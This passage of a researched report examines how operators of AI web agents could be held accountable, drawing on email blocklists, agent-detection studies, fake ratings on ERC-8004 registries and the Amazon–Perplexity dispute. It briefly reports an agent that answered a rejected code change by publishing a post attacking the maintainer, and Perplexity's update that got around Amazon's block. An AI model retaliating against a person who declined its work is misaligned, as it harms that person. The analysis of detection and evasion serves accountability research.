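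Open-source agents are even harder to hold accountable because anyone can download and run one, and there may be no domain to put on a blocklist.

In February 2026, an agent under the name MJ Rathbun offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. After Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Shambaugh could not find out who was running the agent. Someone who claimed to be the operator later contacted him anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment.

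The agent had a stable name and public accounts, so other projects could recognise and refuse it. But this put little pressure on its operator, who could start another agent under a different name. Public embarrassment, which influenced the worst spam senders in the American trial, is also much less effective against an anonymous operator.

### Recognising agents that don't sign

Websites can try to recognise unsigned agents by how they behave. Wang and colleagues built a test website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and wrote in a forum. They recorded about 1,000 visits by each of seven agents and 546 visits by 56 students. They then trained a program to tell the agents from the students and from one another.

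They measured its performance with the *F1 score*, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the program misses a particular agent's visits or wrongly attributes other visits to that agent. The program scored about 0.82 using technical details of the browser, 0.999 using typing, scrolling and mouse movements, and a perfect 1 using both kinds of evidence.

The program scored lower on tasks that were not in its training data. With behaviour alone, it scored between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task. Adding the browser details raised the score to between 0.93 and 0.97, but this may be too optimistic because the local agents ran on the same few computers throughout, and the program could have learned to recognise the computers. The behaviour-only scores may be too pessimistic for a site that only needs to distinguish agents from people, because the program also had to identify the agent.

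Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, ran a similar test with 30 people, three traditional crawlers, and six agents that each visited their site 30 times. Their program identified every agent and person correctly from their behaviour. After only three requests, however, its F1 score was just above 0.6, so a site that must decide immediately would make many mistakes.

The perfect result is also partly due to the design of the test. Four of the agents skipped the last task, and the program could use which pages a visitor had opened. The people all used the researchers' laptop, which may have made their connections easier to recognise. The result for behaviour did not change when Kang and colleagues removed details that could reveal the source of the traffic, but they did not test people on different devices.

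Thirty people are also too few to show that such a program is safe for the public. Even if it misclassified one person in ten, it would have about a 4% chance of making no mistakes among 30. If 100,000 people visit a site in a day and the program mistakes even 1% of them for agents, the site will wrongly challenge or block 1,000 people.

Neither team tested its program against an operator who was trying to avoid recognition, and both expect agents to change. Wang and colleagues say an arms race is likely. Kang and colleagues argue that imitating a person convincingly on every measure would take a lot of resources, but they left testing this for later.

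Watching visitors this closely also affects their privacy. Kang and colleagues cite research in which browsing behaviour removed 78% to 85% of a user's anonymity within the first minute of a session. A site that collects this data to find agents could also use it to recognise people.

Above all, these programs identify the software, not the operator. A site that learns a visitor is using Browser Use, a popular open-source agent, still does not know which of the agent's many users is responsible. Blocking all of them would be another collective sanction, and the software's developers could not expel the abuser.

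Recognition could still support accountability indirectly. If a site gives signed agents more access than unsigned ones, honest operators have a reason to sign, and those who do sign risk losing the extra access if they misbehave.

### Evaders who still need a name

Domain sanctions work best against operators whose customers need to find them. MaxiDed could spread its servers across 394 hosts, but it sold them through one public web shop for years. A service that helps people break ticket limits would also need a website, a way to take payments and some reputation among buyers. If its traffic came from thousands of homes, ticket sites could not stop it by blocking that traffic. A registrar could do more damage by suspending its domain, as could a payment company by cutting off its payments.

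Sanctions can also influence well-known companies with local agents, because these companies could damage their brand and lose many honest customers. This holds provided that websites can recognise the agents and the companies can match a complaint to an account.

The sanction has almost no effect on a person who buys a domain for one afternoon, or who runs an open-source agent at home without a domain. A website has to rely on things that such a person cannot replace as easily, such as an old account, a payment card or a delivery address. For the ticket site, a limit per payment card would therefore work better than listing the agent's domain.

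## Open registries that score agents

The main alternative to a company-run list such as Cloudflare's is an open registry, where anyone can register an agent, rate it or read its ratings. ERC-8004 is a standard for such registries on Ethereum and other blockchains, which are public databases that many computers maintain jointly so that no single company can alter them. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis published the first draft of *ERC-8004* in August 2025, and the first registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. According to CryptoSlate, Ethereum's official account said AI services could use them to "interoperate without gatekeepers".

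### From registration to rating

The standard describes three registries:

- The **identity registry** gives each agent a number and records who owns it.
- The **reputation registry** stores ratings.
- The **validation registry** is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who puts up a deposit and repeats the job.

The first two produced the rating of agent 22396 on Base, a blockchain with lower fees than Ethereum. The process works like this:

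1. The owner registers the agent from a *wallet*, an account on the blockchain that anyone can create. The registry issues the next free number as a token, which the owner can later sell along with the agent's record.
2. The owner can link the number to a file that describes the agent and lists its services.
3. Someone submits a rating, which consists of a number, up to two labels and an optional link to supporting evidence. The registry rejects ratings from the owner's wallet and from wallets the owner has authorised to manage the agent. It doesn't check whether the reviewer has ever used the agent.
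4. A buyer looks up the ratings and chooses which reviewers and labels to count. The registry returns the average.

On 2 June 2026, QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026) showed a score of 88 for agent 22396 under the label "sybil-resistance". In the comment, the reviewer praised checks that a real person is behind an agent, but attached no document. A buyer could see which wallet had left the rating, but not whether the wallet's owner had ever dealt with the agent.

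The first draft allowed ratings only from customers the agent had authorised in advance. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, kept this rule but acknowledged that it only partly prevented fake ratings. The registries now in use have dropped the rule, and QuickNode (2026) confirms that almost anyone with a wallet can leave a rating. This makes fake ratings easier to post, but it also lets victims complain. Under the old rule, the ticket site could have rated the ticket-buying assistant only with the assistant's permission.

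### Half a million agents and very few real reviews

*Web3 × AI Agents*, a survey by Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025, since updated), reports 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains and 505,567 ratings as of 1 September 2026. The ratings came from only 21,872 wallets. On BNB Chain, 29,626 ratings came from 108 wallets, and on Gnosis every rating came from a single wallet.

Registrations are also a poor guide to the number of agents. Wallets on BNB Chain registered an average of 1.2 agents each, which Shen and colleagues think is consistent with people creating wallets to collect free tokens. On Avalanche, 54 wallets registered about 33 agents each. A limit on registrations per wallet would stop the practice on Avalanche but not the one on BNB Chain.

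In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, along with the linked files, transaction fees and related payments. They found no validation registry in use on any of the three.

| | Ethereum | BNB Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
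| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Many of the registered agents were copies. A single description, of a trading agent, appeared in the files of 49,187 agents.

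Only 772 of the 155,300 ratings included a claimed proof of payment. Some of the others may be genuine, since an agent can work for free or take payment in another way. But on Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent a payment of the type used by x402, a system that lets programs pay each other small amounts automatically. One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.

Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers, or Sybil identities, by tracing where each reviewer's wallet got its first money and flagging groups of wallets funded from the same source. Two strangers may have bought their currency from the same exchange, so this method can flag innocent people, and the percentages of flagged reviewers could be too high.

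The largest groups are harder to explain innocently. On Base, one party funded 80 wallets that each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them then did nothing more. On BNB Chain, 20 wallets that shared a funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the chain's total.

Among agents that had both suspect and other ratings, the suspect ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Chain. Some suspect ratings may therefore be automated filler rather than advertising.

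OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that agents with more activity on Ethereum tended to have better reputations after adjustments. This is weak evidence that the scores reflect good service, because an owner with many wallets can manufacture both activity and ratings.

### The price of a good score

Suppose a buyer trusts any agent with an average rating of at least 90 out of 100. If an agent has *n* ratings averaging *m*, its owner can reach 90 by adding *n* × (90 − *m*) / 10 ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with four ratings that average 85 needs two more ratings of 100.

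Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent needed only one fake rating to pass the threshold. The median cost was therefore the fee for a single rating, which was $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BNB Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum. Among agents on Base with payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received $0.70, 259 times the cost of the fake rating.

Ruining a competitor's score can be equally cheap because the registry accepts numbers far outside the range from 0 to 100. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. The registry allows such numbers so that reviewers can also record measures such as revenue and response times. A buyer who averages everything could combine a quality score of 80 with revenue of $1,600.

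The standard's designers didn't intend buyers to rely on this average. They warn that fake reviewers can distort it, and they expect other services to work out which reviewers are credible. Some services calculate their own scores, but Xiong and colleagues say the expected system for rating the reviewers doesn't exist yet. They did not establish that any buyer had lost money because of a fake rating.

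One clear advantage of the registries over company-run lists is that outsiders can check them. Xiong's team could find the suspicious groups because the ratings and payments are public, whereas the data behind Gmail's or Cloudflare's judgements isn't open to outsiders in the same way.

### Why strangers' praise counts for little in email

Gmail relies largely on its own users' reactions, so to improve their record, spammers must send messages those users want or control many Gmail accounts and use them to fake interest. Praise on another website would not help, even from a large number of people.

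Shared blocklists use outside opinions too, but they mainly record abuse, so a spammer can't get off one by collecting good ratings. Attackers can get innocent senders listed, as the HADES research showed, but they have to fool the blocklist's maintainer, whereas on an open registry they can simply submit a bad rating.

Gmail also has a stronger incentive to judge accurately than an anonymous reviewer does. If Gmail trusts the wrong sender, its own users get the spam and may complain, but the reviewer loses nothing when a buyer believes a false rating.

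However, Gmail can rely on its own evidence only because it handles so much mail. A small shop has no record of an agent it encounters for the first time, and an open registry could fill that gap if its ratings were honest. One proposal on Ethereum's standards site tries to combine the two approaches. Each participant could consider others' endorsements of an agent, but its own refusal to trust the agent would override them.

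### Repairs and what they cost newcomers

Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a payment or task that the registry can verify. Reviewers can currently enter anything as proof. On Base, the researchers flagged 92.6% of ratings with a claimed proof of payment, and the same share of ratings with no evidence.

Real verification of payments would stop people from rating agents they had never paid, but an owner could still pay its own agent from a second wallet and get the money back. The payments can also be tiny. Shen and colleagues examined 432,913 x402 payments on Base and found a median of $0.0012. On the day with the highest dollar volume, at least 42% of that volume came from the same dollars moving between wallets.

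If only paying customers could rate an agent, an honest newcomer would need to find some before it could earn any rating, which would be especially hard for a free service. The rule would also prevent most websites that an agent had abused from rating it, since they are usually not its customers. A registry meant to hold operators accountable would need a separate way for these websites to submit evidence.

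A registry could limit each reviewer's weight by counting each wallet once, so the 1,181 ratings from one reviewer would count as one. Using the median instead of the average would also stop a single extreme rating from deciding the score. But wallets are cheap, and new agents have few honest ratings to offset fake ones. If an agent has three honest ratings, four fake zeros would bring its median to zero, for about one cent in fees on Base. Even if it had 1,000 honest ratings, 1,001 fake zeros would do the same for about $2.70, plus the cost of setting up the wallets.

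Xiong and colleagues therefore suggest limiting votes per person or source of funds. This would make mass faking harder, but honest customers of the same exchange might have to share one vote, much as people behind a shared internet address share a rate limit.

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) introduces Cairn, a rating service that limits the effect of each rating and halves its weight every three days. One rating of zero lowers a new agent's score only from 0.5 to 0.458. In simulations, the scores were reliable while most reviewers were honest, but failed abruptly as the share of malicious reviewers approached half. If anyone can create wallets and review with them, an attacker can pay for enough wallets to reach that share.

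Cairn also doesn't recommend agents with too little recent evidence. Under its default formula, an agent that gets one rating a week never qualifies, even if every rating is perfect. This protects buyers from unknown agents, but it also makes it hard for small, honest agents to find customers.

Two proposals would make reviewers risk money. In *ERC-8004*, the standard's online discussion, one participant proposed that anyone who reports an agent should post a deposit, and that others should have time to challenge the report. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reviewers post a similar deposit with their ratings and lose it if a rating is successfully disputed.

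The deposit has to be large if few fakes are caught. Suppose a fake rating earns its author $0.70 and has a 10% chance of being caught. The deposit must then exceed $7 to make faking unprofitable, so an honest reviewer would have to lock up ten times what the median paid agent on Base had received. Few customers would review a new agent on those terms, and a small website might not report abuse. Someone would also have to judge disputes, which would bring back part of the central authority that open registries try to avoid.

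**Trust limits can cap how much a buyer loses.** *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) tests a prototype payment system that replaces the public score with limits on trust between particular agents. If A trusts B for $10 and B trusts C for $10, A can pay C up to $10 through that chain. Each payment temporarily uses up the trust along its path. Good or neutral feedback from the buyer restores it, while bad feedback removes it permanently. Good feedback also creates direct trust between the buyer and the seller.

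Under this system, a cheat gains nothing by having fake identities praise one another. Suppose two honest agents each trust a cheat for $10, and the cheat creates 10,000 identities that trust each other for $1,000 each. Honest buyers still can't have more than $20 at risk at one time. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk stayed at its limit, while under two simple public scoring rules it grew in proportion to the number of fakes.

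The cap limits losses at any one moment, not the total over time. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the feedback deadline, the system restores the trust and the cheater can use it again. The system also depends on someone choosing honest agents to supply the first trust.

Newcomers can pay one of these agents for an initial amount of trust. A new seller would have to pay an unrecoverable $50 fee to accept $50 in purchases at once. A seller who expects years of business may find this worthwhile, but a student trying out an agent probably won't.

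AgentValve would also refuse many honest payments while agents have few connections to each other. On a network of 1,055 agents derived from Ethereum transactions, it admitted at most half of the sampled payments. On larger artificial networks with more connections, it admitted nearly all of them. Processing a common payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21 at Ethereum's prices. That is far more than the typical x402 payment on Base is worth, although fees on Base are lower.

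AgentValve protects buyers from dishonest sellers, but the ticket site could use the same idea to protect itself from a dishonest buyer. It could let a new agent place one small order, then raise the limit after several orders without trouble. The limit would have to apply to each operator or payment card, not to each agent.

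## Who controls the lists and who can appeal

Open registries were meant to work without a central authority, but their scores are still too easy to fake. A website that can't judge agents itself will therefore probably rely on a list kept by a company or other organisation, as many mail administrators do. Email has worked this way for almost thirty years, which is long enough to show who ends up in charge and what a wrongly listed sender can do about it.

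### From volunteers to large providers

Volunteers ran many of the early email blocklists. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, compare the history of spam filtering with that of ad blockers, recommendation systems and automated investment advice. They write that any mail administrator could use the early lists, that the criteria were fairly clear, and that people argued in public about who should be able to list a sender and on what grounds. Some lists unfairly covered whole regions or internet providers, which critics called "digital redlining", but a listed sender could usually find the entry and dispute it.

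From the mid-2000s, spammers sent most of their mail through botnets, and large mailbox providers responded with machine-learning filters trained on mail from all their customers. Training on more mail improved the filters, which gave Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo an advantage volunteers could not match. Much less spam reached people's inboxes. However, a sender can't find out from such a filter why a message went to the spam folder, and has no blocklist entry to dispute.

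Gamba and colleagues conclude that inboxes improved while people lost the ability to challenge the rules in an organised way. They leave open whether better filtering required that loss.

They probably overstate the loss when they describe the industry's main forum, the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group, as closed to the senders whose mail it affects. The group restricts its membership and meets privately, but it publishes recommendations and its members include large sending companies, so only small senders lack a voice.

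Shared blocklists are also still widely used. Spamhaus's lists protected about 650 million email users in 2006, and Spamhaus now says it reaches 4.5 billion mailboxes. That figure overstates how many people a listing can cut a sender off from, because one person may have several mailboxes and many providers treat a listing as one signal among others. Spamhaus still has a lot of influence for a nonprofit company in Andorra that had 38 employees in 2013.

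### Do small senders suffer?

A small organisation that struggles to get its mail delivered can solve the problem by moving to Google or Microsoft, so reputation systems may have helped these companies grow. But both also offer storage, calendars and security for less than it costs to employ an administrator, so many customers would have moved even without delivery problems.

An organisation whose only problem is delivery can keep its own mailboxes and send outgoing mail through a specialised sending company, which is cheaper than moving the mailboxes too. One that does move its mailboxes probably wants more than better delivery. This suggests that reputation systems push small senders mainly towards sending companies, and that cost and convenience explain more of the growth of Gmail and Outlook than reputation systems do. A survey of organisations that switched would be better evidence than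 this inference.

Direct evidence of harm is limited. Gamba and colleagues report that small senders face "significant and often opaque barriers" but give no figures, and the four-person company in IBM's article is a single anecdote.

Any system that judges senders by their complaint rates will make more mistakes about small senders. If a club sends 200 messages and one reader marks the message as spam, the club's complaint rate is 0.5%, above Google's 0.3% limit. A retailer that sends 200,000 messages needs 600 complaints to reach that limit. Google reserves its strictest rules for bulk senders, which protects the club to some extent. A student who runs one agent would have the same problem under a system based on complaint rates.

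### When a list closes or breaks

In August 2003 the blocklist Osirusoft closed after weeks of attacks that flooded its servers with traffic. As it shut down, it began reporting every address on the internet as listed, so mail servers that still relied on it refused legitimate mail from everywhere.

Other keepers have closed lists the same way. Lewis and Sergeant explain that keepers usually did this to force administrators to remove a dead list from their settings, and they tell keepers not to do it.

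A list can also start blocking everyone after its maintainer abandons it. If the list's domain expires and a new owner points every name under it to an advertising page, every lookup gets an answer, so every sender appears to be on the list. As a safeguard, Levine's technical format requires that a working list always include the test address 127.0.0.2 and never include 127.0.0.1. Finding 127.0.0.1 on a list therefore shows that the list is broken, but this only helps administrators who run the test.

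Spamhaus, by contrast, survived an attack in March 2013. It had listed CyberBunker, a Dutch host that accepted nearly any customer, and soon afterwards Spamhaus's servers received up to 300 gigabits of junk traffic a second, about three times the previous public record. Other companies helped, including Cloudflare, which spread the traffic across its worldwide network. A court later convicted CyberBunker's owner for his part in the attack.

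These attacks are one reason control of blocklists becomes concentrated. Blocklists anger people who control many hijacked computers, so anyone who runs one needs either very large servers or a powerful ally. Anyone who starts an independent list of abusive agents should expect the same attacks, and might end up depending on the company whose list they meant to compete with.

A blocklist can shut down even when a company owns it. SORBS began as one person's project in 2001 and passed to two software companies in turn. The second, Proofpoint, shut it down on 5 June 2024. In April 2021 it had listed about 512 million IPv4 addresses, or 12% of the total. Most were listed only because they appeared to belong to home connections or others whose addresses change, not because anyone had sent spam from them.

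If a blocklist stops responding to queries, mail servers let more spam through. But if a list of approved agents went offline, websites that admitted only those agents would turn away every agent until somebody changed the settings.

### Getting off a list

To get off one of Spamhaus's lists, a sender first looks up its address or domain on Spamhaus's website to find out which list it is on. The next step depends on the list:

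- **Automatic lists of infected or suspicious machines.** The sender fixes the fault and requests removal, usually through an online form.
- **The list of home and other addresses that shouldn't send mail directly.** Someone who runs a legitimate mail server at a fixed address can ask for an exception.
- **The main list of known spammers and their hosts.** The internet provider or host responsible for the address has to contact Spamhaus. The host's customer can't do it.

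The last rule puts pressure on hosts, but it leaves innocent customers dependent on their host to get delisted. People caught in SORBS's escalated listings also could not remove their own addresses.

Spamhaus's staff decide these requests, so the organisation that made the listing also hears the appeal. This is quick when the listing was a simple mistake. It works less well when the sender disputes the policy, or when the staff consider the listing correct but the sender did nothing wrong and only has an address near a spammer's.

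Some list keepers have demanded a fee or a donation to charity for removal. Lewis and Sergeant say keepers must not do this, because it looks too much like extortion. Charging for removal would also give keepers a reason to list more people.

Large companies tend to get off blocklists quickly because they can fix the problem themselves. In August 2010 Spamhaus listed some of Google's IP addresses because spammers were using Google Docs, and it removed the listing after Google soon dealt with the spam. A florist renting an IP address from a slow host would have had to wait for the host to act, even if the florist had done nothing wrong.

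Spamhaus has also become less open in one respect. It used to publish a register of spammers whom at least three internet providers had cut off, with public information about them and their aliases, but it withdrew the register from public view some time after 2023. This may protect people from false accusations, but it makes Spamhaus's work harder for outsiders to check.

### Taking a blocklist to court

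In September 2006 e360 Insight, an American bulk-email company, sued Spamhaus in Illinois for putting it on a blocklist. Spamhaus, then based in Britain, argued that the court had no authority over it and stopped taking part. The judge therefore ruled for e360 by default and awarded it $11.7 million, which Spamhaus said it would not pay.

Next, e360 asked the judge to have Spamhaus's domain name suspended. He refused because shutting down all of Spamhaus's lawful online activities would have been out of proportion to the offence. Critics similarly argue that wide blocklists do disproportionate harm to innocent customers.

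Spamhaus appealed and got the award thrown out. The judge set a lower award of $27,002 in 2010, but the appeals court threw that out too, and the final award in September 2011 was $3. By then e360 had been out of business for more than three years, which it blamed on its legal bills.

Spamhaus's victory doesn't show that the listing was correct. Spamhaus lost on liability by default, and the later rulings were about how much money e360 could prove it had lost. The courts took five years and never tested the evidence that e360 was a spammer, so they would have been just as useless as an appeals process for an honest sender.

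Spamhaus was also sued in London in 2014 by two Californian email marketers. Spamhaus failed to get the case dismissed early, but the marketers eventually dropped it and paid Spamhaus's costs.

American law also protects blocking in cases that the defendant contests. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields companies that in good faith restrict access to material they consider objectionable, as well as those who supply the technical means to do so. In 2008 another federal judge in Illinois relied on it to reject e360's suit against Comcast, an internet provider that had blocked e360's mail. Comcast would still have won if it had blocked the mail by honest mistake.

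In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 does not protect a company that blocks a competitor's program for anticompetitive reasons. The case involved two makers of security software, but this limit could also matter for agents. A blocked competitor still has to show that the block broke some other law.

### Who decides which agents may visit

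Cloudflare handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, so its list of approved bots could become as important to agents as Spamhaus's lists are to email senders. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, supports the signature standard but objects to the programme Cloudflare built on it. Cloudflare decides which signatures to trust. At the time, it also removed inactive bots from the list and restored them when they returned, so an agent used only at tax time could lose its place every summer.

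Nemethi accepts that vetting and minimum-traffic requirements make the list more reliable for Cloudflare's customers, but argues that they also protect Cloudflare's business, because an agent's signature is most useful on Cloudflare's own network. Nemethi was writing for a group that promotes agents, before Cloudflare introduced separate controls for different kinds of bots.

Cloudflare's defenders can answer that websites choose their own rules. The signature standard is also open, so any site or Cloudflare competitor can check a signature without asking Cloudflare. Most sites need help judging agents, and a small shop that can't do it alone might otherwise block them all.

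The argument that websites choose is weaker if they rarely change the default settings. Gamba and colleagues cite a study of an automated investment service that by default put half of a customer's money in shares. Customers who had previously held only shares stayed at the default, and first-time users were the least likely to change it. Website owners may know more about their settings than novice investors do, but many of them chose Cloudflare so they wouldn't have to think about bots.

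Suppose Cloudflare began blocking unapproved agents by default, and 90% of its customers kept that setting. An unapproved agent would lose access to about 18% of all websites at once, though hardly any of their owners had considered the agent. Each owner could still let the agent in, but its operator would have to persuade them one at a time.

Gamba and colleagues see a similar risk in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Anyone can propose changes to it, but large members of its host foundation, including Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, control the foundation's budget and membership rules. User groups have no seat and no formal way to contest a decision.

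Web Bot Auth looks better by this test. The IETF is developing it in public, and its parent body's guidance favours ordinary users when interests conflict. But the working group's charter leaves out reputation, so the decisions that hurt operators most, such as who goes on a list and who gets a bad rating, are made outside that process.

### Tokens instead of names

Another plan would reduce the need for a list of names. In June 2026 Cloudflare announced that it was working with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify on Private Access Control Tokens, according to Pipeline's *Cloudflare Collaborates With Leading Browsers*. A site with good reason to believe a visitor is a real person, perhaps because she has had an account there for years, would give her browser an anonymous token. The browser could then show the token to other sites as proof that a human is involved. The companies intend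 to design the tokens so that sites can't use them to identify or track her.

This resembles the signed but anonymous identifier that Friedman and Resnick proposed in the 1990s. It could help people who share an address with an abuser or use a little-known agent, since they could prove themselves even if the address or agent lacked a good record. But an anonymous token can't carry a bad record. The woman who wanted 160 tickets could present a different token for each of her forty accounts unless the issuers limited how many each person could get.

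The plan also creates a new gatekeeper, because somebody must decide which sites may issue tokens. If most issuers are large platforms, people without accounts there could face more checks than account holders. The announcement doesn't specify who may issue tokens or how someone refused a token could appeal.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon wants to keep Perplexity's shopping agent off its website, and also competes with it. The agent is an assistant in Perplexity's browser, Comet, that can shop for its user. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's account of how the dispute began. On 19 August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released an update that got around it. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September and sued in November.

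The lawsuit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), a judge ordered Perplexity on 9 March 2026 to keep its agents off Amazon and destroy the data they had collected, but the Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. Comet's assistant runs in the browser on the user's own computer, so the judges reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary users of agents into criminals. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) stresses that the ruling is narrow. It covers only "access" under these laws, on the evidence so far, and leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable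 in other ways. Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relied on contract law instead of hacking law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The evening before, it had started blocking Muse, a new assistant from Meta. Customers who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message that an unauthorised agent was breaking the site's conditions of use.

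Amazon's block on Muse shows that a website can refuse an agent it recognises without going to court. Amazon also tried to stop Perplexity by law, which required persuading judges, and has so far failed. Meta would now have to find a legal reason why Amazon must let Muse in.

#### Security or competition?

Amazon says that companies offering to shop for customers should "operate openly" and respect a store's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. It told Bishop (*Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, 2026) that its concerns about Muse, Meta's AI assistant, were security, privacy and transparency. According to Constantin, Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use passwords without being able to see them.

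Perplexity says Amazon is trying to suppress a competitor that threatens its advertising and its efforts to sell customers more. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, argued in a court brief with Mozilla and others that Comet would be much less useful if Amazon could force it to exclude Amazon from its searches. Comet can compare shops, while Amazon's own shopping assistant, Rufus, covers only products sold on Amazon.

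The brief also cites an estimate that restrictions on airfare comparison sites cost American travellers $7.3 billion a year. This evidence is second-hand, comes from one side of a lawsuit, and concerns airlines, but it shows that keeping out comparison tools could be costly.

Both explanations of Amazon's behaviour are probably partly right. An agent that hides its identity is hard to hold accountable, and Amazon has good reason to worry about stolen passwords. But Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, which is partly a complaint about lost sales. And it asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, not just to make Muse identify itself. A good test is whether Amazon would admit a competitor's agent that signed every request and never stored a password. If it would not, better identification will not settle the dispute and may only make competitors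 easier to block.

This is also why a website's own block and a shared listing deserve different treatment. If Amazon refuses Muse, Muse's users can still shop elsewhere. But if Amazon's complaint also put Muse on a list that thousands of other shops followed, one competitor could cut it off from most of the market.

#### Who answers for the agent?

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning makes it harder to hold operators legally responsible, at least under hacking law, when their agents run on users' own computers. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster sued RMG, a company that supplied ticket-buying software to brokers. As Goldman reads the case, the brokers ran the software themselves, while RMG relayed their requests through many addresses to make them harder to block. Ticketmaster won on several grounds. Goldman suggests that courts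 may have to look closely at how much an operator helps its users, and that an operator could become responsible once it helps enough.

The operator of the invented ticket assistant would probably be easier to hold responsible than Comet's operator, because the assistant runs on its operator's own servers. An operator could therefore reduce its legal risk by moving its agent onto users' machines, where websites would also find the agent harder to recognise.

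### What a fair list would need

Amazon wants agents to identify themselves and accept a site's refusal. Lewis and Sergeant want blocklists to publish their criteria, keep listings temporary and give listed parties a private way to request removal. Nemethi wants a neutral directory that no single company controls, and standard error codes so that an agent can find out why a site refused it. Gamba and colleagues want records of agents' actions that outsiders can inspect, seats for users and public-interest groups, and a formal way to challenge decisions.

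Most of these safeguards would help dishonest operators too:

| Safeguard | How it would help an honest operator | How an abuser could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | It knows what to avoid | Stay just inside the limits |
| Notice before listing | It can fix a fault first | Finish the job before the listing starts |
| Evidence | It can find the user responsible or show a mistake | Learn which traps to avoid |
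| Expiry | An old mistake doesn't last for ever | Wait, then start again |
| Appeal | Someone can correct the keeper | Flood the reviewers with false appeals |

To limit some of this, a keeper could give an established operator with a good record a week's notice before listing it, but immediately list a day-old domain that is opening thousands of accounts and hold the hearing afterwards. The keeper could also show the operator the time and type of each offence without revealing which trap recorded it.

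Appeals are harder to organise. Suppose a list has 10,000 entries, 1% of them are wrong, and everyone appeals. Reviewers would have to read 9,900 bad appeals to find 100 good ones. A fee refunded to successful appellants would discourage bad appeals, but it would also deter people with little money, and Lewis and Sergeant's objection to charging for removal would still apply to everyone who lost. The reviewers should also be independent of the list's keeper, so somebody else would have to pay them.

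Several competing lists would give an operator some protection even without a good appeals process. Suppose three lists each catch 80% of abusive operators and wrongly list 1% of honest ones. If a website blocks an operator only when at least two lists agree, it will block about 90% of abusive operators and only about 0.03% of honest ones. Both rates are better than any single list's, but they depend on the lists making their mistakes independently, and lists that copy from each other would repeat the same errors.

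Competition also requires that new lists can get started. The volunteers who maintain EasyList, the main list of ad-blocking rules, let anyone copy it and run their own version. Gamba and colleagues report that wrong entries could still stay on the list for weeks or months, but people who disagree with the maintainers can start another list from the same data. Cloudflare bases its trust bands on traffic that only it sees, so a competitor could copy the published ratings but could not check or update them unless websites could send their own records of agents' behaviour to more than one list.
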